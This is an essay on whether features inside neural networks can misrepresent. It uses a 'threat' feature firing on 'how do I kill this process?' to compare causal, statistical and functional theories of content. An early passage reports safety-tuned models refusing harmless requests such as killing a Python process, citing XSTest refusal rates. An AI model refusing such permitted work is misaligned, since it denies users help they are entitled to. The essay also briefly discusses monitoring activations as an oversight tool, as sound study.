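# Can a Learned Feature Be Wrong? Content and Error Conditions Inside Neural Networks

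## What a feature is, and five explanations of one that fires on harmless text

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Much of their work consists of finding internal states that seem to stand for something, which they call features, and giving each one a short English label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "deception" or "threat". Philosophers have long worked on the closely related question of what makes a state of a brain, or of anything else, about one thing and not another.

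Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a language model that is active on death threats, ransom notes and menacing emails, and labels it "threat". Then the feature is also active when someone types "how do I kill this process?", an ordinary question about stopping a frozen program. The feature may be wrong, or it may be correctly detecting something broader than threats, such as violent wording, in which case the researcher's label is too narrow. Which explanation is right depends on what the feature represents, and people disagree about what determines that.

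Language models have mishandled this kind of sentence before. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts, contrasting "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", for example. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 refused none of the safe prompts that relied on double meanings or figures of speech. *XSTest* attributes the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words. Those models are three years old, but *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) still reproduces replies in which safety-tuned models decline to explain how to kill a Python process, including one that adds that it is important to handle processes responsibly. These refusals are only outputs, however, and don't show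 which internal state was active or what that state represented.

### Activations, directions and latents

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes new numbers from the earlier ones. These numbers are called activations. In some parts of the network, each activation is the output of a single neuron. Early attempts to find features in single neurons often failed because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

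The alternative is to look for a direction. A list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a direction in that space gives each neuron a weight. With three neurons, the weights might be 0.8, 0 and 0.6. A text that produces activations of 5, 2 and 5 then scores 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 along that direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions of this sort. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network holds more of these directions than it has neurons. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These interfere with each other very little if only a few are active at once.

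If features overlap like this, someone has to unmix them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f(x) is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes every f(x) as a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results set to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of all the strengths. The penalty makes nearly every f(x) zero on any given token. Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized model from the AI company Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer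 than 300 latents were active on a token, and the approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A latent is therefore a researcher's estimate of a feature, and that feature may not exist. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

The autoencoder's training doesn't label its latents. Researchers do that afterwards by reading the passages on which a latent is most active and writing a description, or by having a language model do so. To check such descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text fitted the proposed description for about a thousand activations of each of four latents. The text fitted well when activations were strong, but less well when they were weak. The "Golden Gate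 Bridge" latent's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, but it also responded more weakly to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. A label based on a latent's strongest activations can easily miss what else activates it more weakly.

Researchers have recently returned to studying individual neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence, and estimated that in one open model about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoders do. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found more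 mixed results. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. Who is right matters little for the question of error, since a neuron labelled "threat" can fire on a question about a frozen program just as a direction can.

### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Williams gives examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* One well-known paper has the sentence "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. Another describes an ideal neuron that fires only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", where the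 feature is a property of the picture.

Philosophers call an internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Using "feature" to mean only the vehicle avoids confusing the two.

The dispute about "how do I kill this process?" is over the feature's content. Nobody disputes that the vehicle was active, since a researcher can measure that. Content brings with it a correctness condition, which is whatever must be true for an active feature to be right. If the content is *threat*, the text has to contain a threat. This question doesn't, so the feature misfires, meaning that it is active although its correctness condition is not met. If the content is *violent wording*, the word "kill" meets the condition and the feature is correct. On both readings the question is a benign input,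 which is one without the harm named in the label.

There may also be no single right answer, because determinacy, the degree to which the facts single out one content from its rivals, can be low. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. These cells could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. If all that counts is the information they carry, they plausibly represent all of these at once. A threat feature with similarly indeterminate content would be wrong under some of its contents and right under others, and the facts wouldn't settle which content to judge it by.

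### Why error matters

Many philosophers hold that a state which cannot misrepresent does not represent at all. If a state is correct no matter what sets it off, they argue, calling it a representation adds nothing to saying that various things set it off. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for representation. Its example is a network that compares shapes and nearly, but not perfectly, carries out the right computation. On some inputs, an internal state with the content "the two shapes are the same" occurs when the shapes differ, and the network outputs the wrong answer. The misrepresentation helps explain that answer, which is a good reason to use the concept of misrepresentation.

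*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a 2025 dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, applies the point to interpretability. A feature for horses might sometimes activate on a cow at night. A researcher who sorts the images that activate it will find horses and a few cows, and may well conclude that the feature is polysemantic, when it actually stands for horses and is occasionally wrong. Methods that look only for correlation cannot distinguish these two cases. Petersen also requires the state to be wrong "by its own lights", not just mismatched with somebody's label. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from trying to meet this demanding standard.

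The question also matters in practice because people who run AI systems have begun to act on internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs catches less. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An alarm that relies on the "threat" feature will go off for programmers with frozen programs, and what an operator should do then depends on why the feature fired.

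### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the feature misfires. Its content is *threat*, and the question about the process contains no threat, so the feature is in error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the underlying principle that activating a state for one thing is an error if the state has the function of representing another. Someone who takes this view therefore has to show that the feature has the function of representing threats and not something looser. If they can, the fault is in the network, and the remedy is more training or a later check that cancels the false alarm.

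Perhaps, though, the content is broader than the label, and the feature represents violent wording, in which case it was right about "kill". Features do turn out to be broader than researchers first thought. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions one that supposedly meant "God" but could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron that first fired on murderous uses of "kill" could come to fire on harmless ones in the same way. Cammarata's example doesn't settle whether the change widened the neuron's content or just made the neuron less accurate about its old content. An operator who accepts the broader content should change the label and add a separate test for real threats.

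The latent may also be a poor estimate of the model's own feature. The network may have a threat feature that correctly stayed inactive on the question, while the autoencoder found a direction slightly off it, or one that blends it with a neighbouring feature. There is good evidence that latents can be this coarse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could also list every London borough, but even in the largest autoencoder the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. On this explanation, the error is in the autoencoder, and a better one would remove the false alarm without any change to the network. The explanation assumes that the model has a feature of its own for the latent to estimate. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one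 true decomposition into parts. If they are right, we would need a standard other than fidelity to the real features to call a latent a poor estimate.

The label may also be wrong. The feature would then represent something that threats share with questions about processes, such as a demand that something stop. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the output towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John, because a model wrote it based on what makes the neuron fire and not on what the neuron contributes to the output. If a label is wrong, it needs to be replaced, and any alarm that depends on it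 should probably be scrapped.

Finally, the concept may be active without anything being asserted. A person who reads "this is not a threat" has to think of threats to understand the sentence, and that isn't a mistake. Williams and colleagues distinguish representing a property from representing a whole proposition, and a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, such as belief. If the feature represents only the idea of a threat, and not the claim that this text is one, it can't be false. The error would be the operator's, for taking the feature's activity to mean that the text is a threat.

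These explanations can overlap. A coarse latent may also have a bad label, and a feature with broad content can still misfire on inputs outside that content.

### An example in numbers

The explanations are easier to compare using an invented set of 10,000 inputs to a model. Of these, 100 contain threats, 400 contain violent words used figuratively, as in "how do I kill this process?", and 9,500 contain neither.

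| Kind of input | Inputs | Inputs on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 90 |
| Figurative uses of violent words | 400 | 200 |
| Neither | 9,500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 |

If the feature's content is *threat*, the feature is right on 90 of its 290 firings, about 31%, and misfires on the other 200. It also stays silent on 10 threats. If the content is instead *violent wording*, and all the threats are violently worded, then all 290 firings are correct, but the feature stays silent on 210 of the 500 inputs it should fire on. Changing the content from *threat* to *violent wording* therefore removes 200 misfires and adds 200 omissions. The feature disagrees with its supposed content on 210 of the 10,000 inputs in both cases, so the total number of errors can't be used to choose between the two.

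An ad hoc content would leave fewer mistakes. If the content is *threat, or a figure of speech of the kind that sets this feature off*, the only mistakes are the 10 threats on which the feature doesn't fire. Such "this or that" contents threaten the idea of error because they can reclassify mistakes as correct firings. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must face it. The counts don't rule out the remaining explanations either. A latent that blends two features could produce these figures, and so could a feature with an irrelevant label or one that asserts nothing.

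Theories of content disagree about which further fact determines what a feature represents: what causes it to fire, what training or evolution selected it for, what people use it for, what it does inside the network, or how the system treats the result.

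## What causes a feature to fire, and why that leaves its content open

The simplest theory of content is that a feature represents whatever causes it to fire. Interpretability researchers often work as if this were true when they label a feature from the passages that activate it. Philosophers began developing such causal theories in the late 1970s, and soon had to explain how a state that represents whatever causes it could ever be wrong.

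### Information that cannot be false

The American philosopher Fred Dretske built the best-known early version on the idea of information. Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody sees the smoke. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives an exact definition. A signal r carries the information that a source s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

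Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain.

Requiring certainty is strict, but a lower threshold would cause problems. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is heavy (0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost in transmission. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely, even though each link meets the threshold. Dretske adds that information would no longer be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

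Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, calls the requirement of certainty a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske defends the requirement by saying that certainty is relative to conditions we hold fixed, which he calls "channel conditions". When we read a fuel gauge, for example, we ignore the possibility that its spring has snapped. Dretske admits that the choice of these conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

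The definition rules out false information. If the gauge can show petrol when the tank is empty, its reading doesn't guarantee that there is petrol, so it never carried that information. Dretske accepts this, and compares misinformation to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. But then information alone can't be the content of a feature that misfires.

The invented threat feature fires on 290 inputs, and there is a threat in only 90 of them (31%). By Dretske's definition, the feature therefore doesn't carry the information that there is a threat, even in those 90 cases. But all 290 inputs are violently worded, compared with 5% of inputs overall, so the feature does carry the information that the wording is violent, and it can't be wrong about that.

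The firing also carries every piece of information that follows from violent wording, just as a signal that something is a square carries the information that it is a rectangle. As Roche and Sober explain in *Disjunction and Distality*, Dretske's theory takes roughly the logically strongest piece of information as the content. In the example, the strongest thing the firing makes certain is that the input is one of the 290 on which the feature fires. Without some further restriction, the rule therefore gives the feature a content that excludes error.

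### Horse, or cow at night

The best-known version of this difficulty is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1984. In one example, horses cause a certain state in someone's brain, and one night a cow outside the window causes it too. We want to say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if the state means whatever causes it, then it means *horse, or cow at night*, and the person has made no mistake.

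Every horse is also a horse-or-cow-at-night, so the broader description is always at least as probable, given the state, as the narrower one. Assigning the state whichever content it makes most probable therefore means choosing the broader content if cows at night ever cause the state.

Fodor thought disjunctive contents were possible, but he wanted a theory to distinguish a state that means *A or B* from a state that means *A* and is sometimes false. Neural networks may well contain both kinds. One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggested that a network with enough components in the right arrangement could recognize objects perfectly even if each component stood for an odd list of alternatives, such as a horse, a cow at night, a submarine or a tarantula's back leg. So we can't solve the problem by banning the word "or" from labels.

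An unwanted cause can also activate a thought without producing a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs. They form no false belief by doing so, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought means *dog* and not *dog, or question about Fido*. Similarly, a request to define the word "threat" could activate a threat feature without any error.

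The disjunction problem concerns alternative causes, while the distality problem concerns successive causes along a single path. When someone sees a horse, light bounces off the horse, an image forms on the retina, and nerve cells fire in sequence until the mental state occurs. In an image model, the path runs from the horse to the light to the pixels to the early layers. A language model is even further from the thing itself. A person intends harm and writes a sentence, software splits the sentence into tokens, and the early layers compute activations from them. A threat feature might represent the intention, the sentence, the word "kill", or a pattern in the layer below.

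The choice of content also determines what counts as an error. If the content is *someone intends harm*, the feature is wrong when it fires on a threat in a novel, but if the content is *the word "kill"*, it is right in both the novel and the frozen program example. The word itself is a plausible candidate for the content when a system has only ever seen text. Isaac (2018) argues that words carry "natural meaning" about other words, as smoke means fire, and that this differs from their conventional meaning about the world.

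### The calculation

The raw counts could not choose between the contents *threat* and *threat or figurative violence*, because each mismatches the firing on 210 of the 10,000 inputs. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, does choose. For a candidate content C and the firing F, it is

I(C; F) = Σ p(c, f) log₂ [p(c, f) / (p(c) p(f))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of content (present or absent) and feature (firing or silent), and the result is in bits. Each fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if content and firing were unrelated.

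| Content | Feature | "Threat" | "Threat or figurative violence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Fires | 0.009 × log₂ 31.03 = 0.0446 | 0.029 × log₂ 20 = 0.1253 |
| Present | Silent | 0.001 × log₂ 0.103 = −0.0033 | 0.021 × log₂ 0.4325 = −0.0254 |
| Absent | Fires | 0.020 × log₂ 0.697 = −0.0104 | 0 |
| Absent | Silent | 0.970 × log₂ 1.00906 = 0.0126 | 0.950 × log₂ 1.02987 = 0.0403 |
| Total | | 0.044 bits | 0.140 bits |

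The broader content, violent wording, therefore scores three times as high as *threat*. The feature never fires on a text without violent wording, but it fires 200 times on texts without a threat. Even figurative violence alone scores 0.076 bits, which is more than *threat* does. By this measure, a researcher choosing between "threat" and "figure of speech" would do better with "figure of speech".

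But *threat or figurative violence* doesn't have the highest score. The content *whatever makes this feature fire* has no mismatches and scores 0.189 bits, which is the entire uncertainty in the firing and the most that any content could score. Mutual information is a sensible way to find out what a feature responds to, but if we also use it to decide what the feature means, we will always choose *whatever makes this feature fire*, and then the feature can never be wrong.

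### Restricting the causes that count

Causal theorists have mostly responded by letting only some causes determine content. Dretske's version uses a learning period to fix content. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, with feedback, until the child develops an internal state that responds to the information that a thing is a bird. That type of state now means *bird*. If an airplane later triggers a state of that type and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief. Blue ink on a map similarly means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land.

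Dretske considers the objection that a child's state could mean *oxygen* rather than *water*, since all the water the child learns from contains oxygen. We can rule this out by testing the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen but won't get a response. However, the threat feature does respond to violent words that aren't threats, and the child says "bird" when shown an airplane. By the same test, then, the child's state seems to mean *bird or airplane* rather than *bird*.

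Fodor made a similar point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts. Suppose a student learns to recognize dogs, graduates, and immediately mistakes a fox for a dog. The same fox would have produced the same response a minute before graduation, so we could arguably say that the student learned *dog or fox*. Appealing to what the teacher intended would explain the content of the student's concept by the content of the teacher's intention. Fodor also doubted that there is a principled point at which learning stops.

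That last doubt has less force for a neural network, because a training run has a final step, although developers often follow one run with another. The fox objection has more force. A language model's training text contains many questions about software, so a feature that now fires on "kill this process" very probably fired on such questions during training too. No teacher marked those firings wrong, because the usual training corrects the model's next-token predictions and doesn't correct features directly. Dretske later proposed a different theory, in which learning gives states their functions.

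In 1977, the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed another way to restrict the causes: count only those that operate under normal or ideal conditions. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, because that is what they would indicate if the weather had been normal. They still mean this even if the tree was older because no ring grew in a freak season. Likewise, only horses cause the horse state in good light, so the state means *horse*, even at night.

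Fodor replies that the state might just as well mean *horse in good light*. Even if it does mean *horse* in good light, we need a reason to think it keeps that meaning in the dark, where it responds to both horses and cows. Normal conditions don't shorten the causal path either, since even in the best light a horse affects the state through an image on the retina.

For a language model, it isn't even clear which conditions are normal. On a site where nobody uses violent words figuratively, the feature would fire on 90 inputs, all of them threats, and we would conclude that its content is *threat*. On a programmers' forum, most firings would come from figures of speech. If normal inputs are the kind the model trained on, they include both threats and figures of speech. We can get *threat* as the content by choosing the right conditions, but the only reason to choose them is that we already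 think the feature means *threat*.

### The strongest statistical connection

More recent theories keep all the causes and compare them. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Marius Usher proposes that a concept represents the kind of thing most likely to have caused it, which need not be the thing that actually did. A cow can then cause a state that represents horses. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out the conditions. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if

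P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other candidate Sⱼ, and

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ

Nothing else sets the state off as reliably as its content does, and no other state is as good a sign of that content. Chris Eliasmith's theory similarly takes content to be the set of causes with the highest statistical dependence on the neural response. Both theories use "mutual information" to mean the quantity for a single pair of events, log₂ [P(R | S) / P(R)], rather than the average over all four combinations. This reverses the result in the example. "Threat" paired with "firing" scores log₂ (0.90 / 0.029), or 4.96 bits, while the broader content scores log₂ (0.58 / 0.029), or 4.32 bits.

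| Measure | Threat | Threat or figurative violence | Whatever makes it fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched inputs | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| Chance of the content, given firing | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of firing, given the content | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average mutual information (bits) | 0.044 | 0.140 | 0.189 |

This is progress, because Usher's first condition favours *threat* over the broader content even though 200 of the 290 firings would then be errors. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that statistical relations can therefore explain misrepresentation without appealing to functions, as the main rival approach does.

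The condition doesn't always select *threat*. Suppose that 40 of the 100 threats contain the words "kill you", and that the feature fires on all 40. The condition then prefers *threat containing "kill you"*, which scores 100%, to *threat*, which scores 90%. It favours ever narrower contents, whereas the previous rule favoured ever broader ones, and *whatever makes it fire* still scores 100%. The condition therefore needs a limit on the candidate contents. In a related theory, the philosopher Robert Rupert limits them to natural kinds such as biological species, but threats aren't a natural kind.

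Artiga and Sebastián's objection is that some errors are too reliable for these theories. Harmless droneflies look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If each insect triggers the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, neither beats the other, and if bees evolve to look a little less like bees, the dronefly wins. Yet it would be odd for the state to mean *dronefly*, because that wouldn't explain why the predator leaves a harmless meal alone. The threat feature has the same weakness. If it fired on 95% of some family of programming jokes, those jokes would displace threats as its content. (Artiga and Sebastián also complain that one could change what a frog's state means by killing some bees. I don't think this follows from the first condition, which depends on how the state responds to bees and not on how many bees there are.)

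The second condition is especially awkward for interpretability. Suppose another feature fires only on ransom notes. It is a better sign of a threat than the original feature, for which the figure is 31%, so under this condition the original feature no longer represents threats. Artiga and Sebastián point out that theories of this kind can't allow two states to have the same content. Yet large sparse autoencoders seem to contain many near-duplicates, such as the eleven latents for San Francisco.

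Distality is harder still. Suppose that 95% of threats produce a certain pattern in an early layer, and that 95% of those patterns make the feature fire. Then only about 90% of threats make it fire, and the pattern is the better candidate. Roche and Sober prove the general result. Let X be the distant cause, C the nearer one and B the state, and suppose that once we know whether C occurred, X tells us nothing more about B. Then

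P(B | X) − P(B) = [P(B | C) − P(B)] × [P(C | X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Whenever X doesn't guarantee C, the last two terms together form a fraction smaller than 1, so X raises the probability of B by less than C does. If we use a theory that selects whatever most reliably produces a state, we will keep moving inwards until we reach the layer just below.

Roche and Sober examined eight theories of content that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem. One that picks the content most probable given the state can handle distality, because the same object may act through many different intermediate states, each less probable than the object. None can handle both problems. Replacing the measures with a correlation coefficient or average mutual information didn't help. They did find a theory that handles both, based on the difference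 between two squared probabilities, but it fails if both competing causes are required to make the state more likely. They don't rule out the approach, and there are infinitely many measures left to try, but I'd be surprised if a formula with no independent motivation turned out to determine what a thought is about.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal connections depend on which. Cows at night cause the horse state only because horses do: if horses didn't cause it, nobody would mistake a cow for one. But horses would go on causing it even if cows never did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state "X" means X on Fodor's theory if

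1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean *food*.

A neural network seems like a good place to test this, since researchers can alter its connections at will. To show that a feature means *threat*, they would have to break the connection between threats and the feature, leave everything else unchanged, and find that questions about killing computer processes no longer activate it. They would then have to restore that connection, break the one between figurative uses and the feature, and find that threats still activate it.

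It is hard to say what breaking one connection would involve. Threats and programmers' questions presumably both activate the feature partly through whatever detects the word "kill". If a researcher cuts that route, the feature may stop firing on both, which suggests that both connections depend on the word. The researcher could instead add wiring that suppresses the feature whenever the text is about software. Threats would still activate it, as Fodor requires. But the researcher could equally add wiring that suppresses it whenever the text addresses a victim, and then programmers' questions would still activate it without the threats. Each change gives a different pattern of dependence. Fodor's theory requires one of them to be the right way to break the connection, and the model's wiring doesn't determine which. Retraining the model until threats no longer activate the feature wouldn't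 settle this either, because retraining can change many connections at once.

The test still has some use. If veiled threats such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop" activated the feature independently of violent wording, we could rule out *violent wording* as the cause on which all the others depend. That would be useful to know even if one rejects the theory.

One standard objection, which Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised in 1994, is that a drug or an electrode could presumably trigger a brain state directly, whether or not horses trigger it. Researchers routinely do the same in a network by setting a feature to a high value. This intervention doesn't depend on threats, so the second condition fails for every feature in every network. One could exclude causes that bypass the input, but would need a reason that doesn't presuppose what the feature means.

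The distality problem also comes back. If horses cause the state only through a certain image on the retina, then breaking the link from image to state also breaks the link from horse to state. But we could break the link from horse to state by changing how horses look, and the image would still cause the state. The image is therefore the more basic cause. If many different images can cause the state, then neither the horse nor any single image is basic, and the theory assigns no content.

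A further problem arises when a system can't tell two things apart. People once called two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, by the single name "jade". Breaking the connection between either mineral and the thought of jade would have broken the other connection too, so the dependence runs both ways and condition 2 fails. A clearer case is a real threat and the same sentence copied into a novel, which are identical sequences of tokens. Given the same context, no change to the network could make a feature respond to one and not the other.

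Fodor wanted to explain why a state means *horse* by saying that cows can cause it only because horses can. He therefore can't give the natural explanation of that dependence, which is that the state means *horse* and people mistake cows for horses, because it relies on the meaning he wanted to explain.

### How the problem reached interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* presents this history to researchers who, in Wentworth's view, are repeating it. Petersen describes a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to a picture of an impersonator. The neuron has the same sort of statistical connection to both, so a theory that bases meaning on that connection implies that the neuron means *Halle Berry or impersonator*. Santa Claus is even harder for such a theory to explain, because there is no Santa for anything to correlate with.

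Wentworth argues that a horse feature that is sometimes wrong can be mistaken for a polysemantic one, and this is the argument that matters most for interpretability. A method that searches for a state active on all horses and only horses may also miss the true horse feature. Measuring what activates the feature more carefully won't fix this, because the measurements were already accurate. In the dialogue, Wentworth suggests looking at what training optimized the feature to do, as one possible approach. Some readers preferred to look at the predictions a system makes from the state, or at the selection it will face in future.

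I think the argument is sound but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It is implausible that the neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text is a citation detector that mistakes Korean for citations. Error is a good explanation when the odd cases resemble the central ones, as cows at night resemble horses and "kill this process" resembles a threat. The dialogue reports no experiment, so we don't know how much apparent polysemanticity is error of this kind. Wentworth also goes too far in claiming that correlational methods don't address misrepresentation at all. Usher's theory is correlational and allows error, though it often misidentifies which cases are errors.

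In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI models become more alike internally as they improve because they are all approaching the same underlying reality. The evidence comes from similarity scores, which measure whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Researchers give both models the same inputs, or give one an image and the other its caption. Landau and Keren object that these scores show only that models organize their inputs alike, not what any state represents or how a model's correct states differ from its mistaken ones.

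In support, they cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that these scores rise with model size even when the models' activations are unrelated. If two models have independent activations with dₓ and d_y dimensions, compared on n inputs, the expected strength of the apparent relationship is dₓd_y / (n − 1), not zero. Wider models therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons.

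Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs of one model so that images no longer matched their captions, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

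Gröger and colleagues' theorem compares one model's activations with another's and involves no target property. Landau and Keren are therefore not quite right to describe it as a proof that chance correlations between activations and "target properties" multiply as models grow. By analogy, a researcher who searches 34 million latents for one that matches threats surely runs a similar risk of a chance match, but Gröger and colleagues didn't prove this.

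The finding itself is also disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a trend by itself when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, because the level expected by chance rises with the models' effective dimension. For the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, applying the correction this way changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

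Landau and Keren's objection doesn't depend on the answer. If two models each have a feature that fires on the same 290 inputs out of 10,000, the two features get the highest possible similarity score. They get that score whether both detect violent wording correctly or both are wrong about the same 200 harmless sentences.

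## Functions as a standard of error, and how precisely they fix content

Whether those 200 firings are wrong may depend on what the feature is for. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, we call it a false alarm even if toast sets it off far more often than fire does, because the alarm is there to warn of fires. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by such functions. But a smoke alarm gets its function from its designers' intentions, so these theories start with functions that don't depend on anybody's intentions, such as those of organs.

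### Pumping and thumping

On the etiological theory of functions ("etiological" means having to do with causes), an item's function is the effect for which selection preserved earlier items of the same type. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to reproduce, so the heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a regular thumping noise that doctors find useful, but the noise isn't its function because it didn't help those ancestors survive and reproduce.

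Something can have a function of this kind without fulfilling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Success doesn't even have to be common, as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016). Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, yet fertilization is still their function.

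Some philosophers define a part's function as what it now contributes to a larger system. But if a function is just what a part is currently disposed to do, a part can't have a function it is unable to perform. Likewise, if a feature's function is whatever it now does in the network, and it now fires on questions about frozen programs, then firing on them is part of its function.

Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains why history helps. A state can fail to be a true representation either because it is false or because it isn't a representation at all, and a theory based only on the state's current relation to its surroundings can't distinguish the two cases. Functions, which depend on history, let us distinguish them, because a false representation has a function it is failing to perform, while something that isn't a representation,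 such as a stone, has no such function.

Etiological functions require some history, though it doesn't have to be genetic. Theorists have also based functions on individual learning, the spread of cultural practices and, in Nicholas Shea's version, past contributions to a system's own survival. A copy of a person that came together by pure accident, the "Swampman" of a thought experiment, has no such history. It would have no etiological functions and therefore, on standard versions of the theory, no thoughts about anything.

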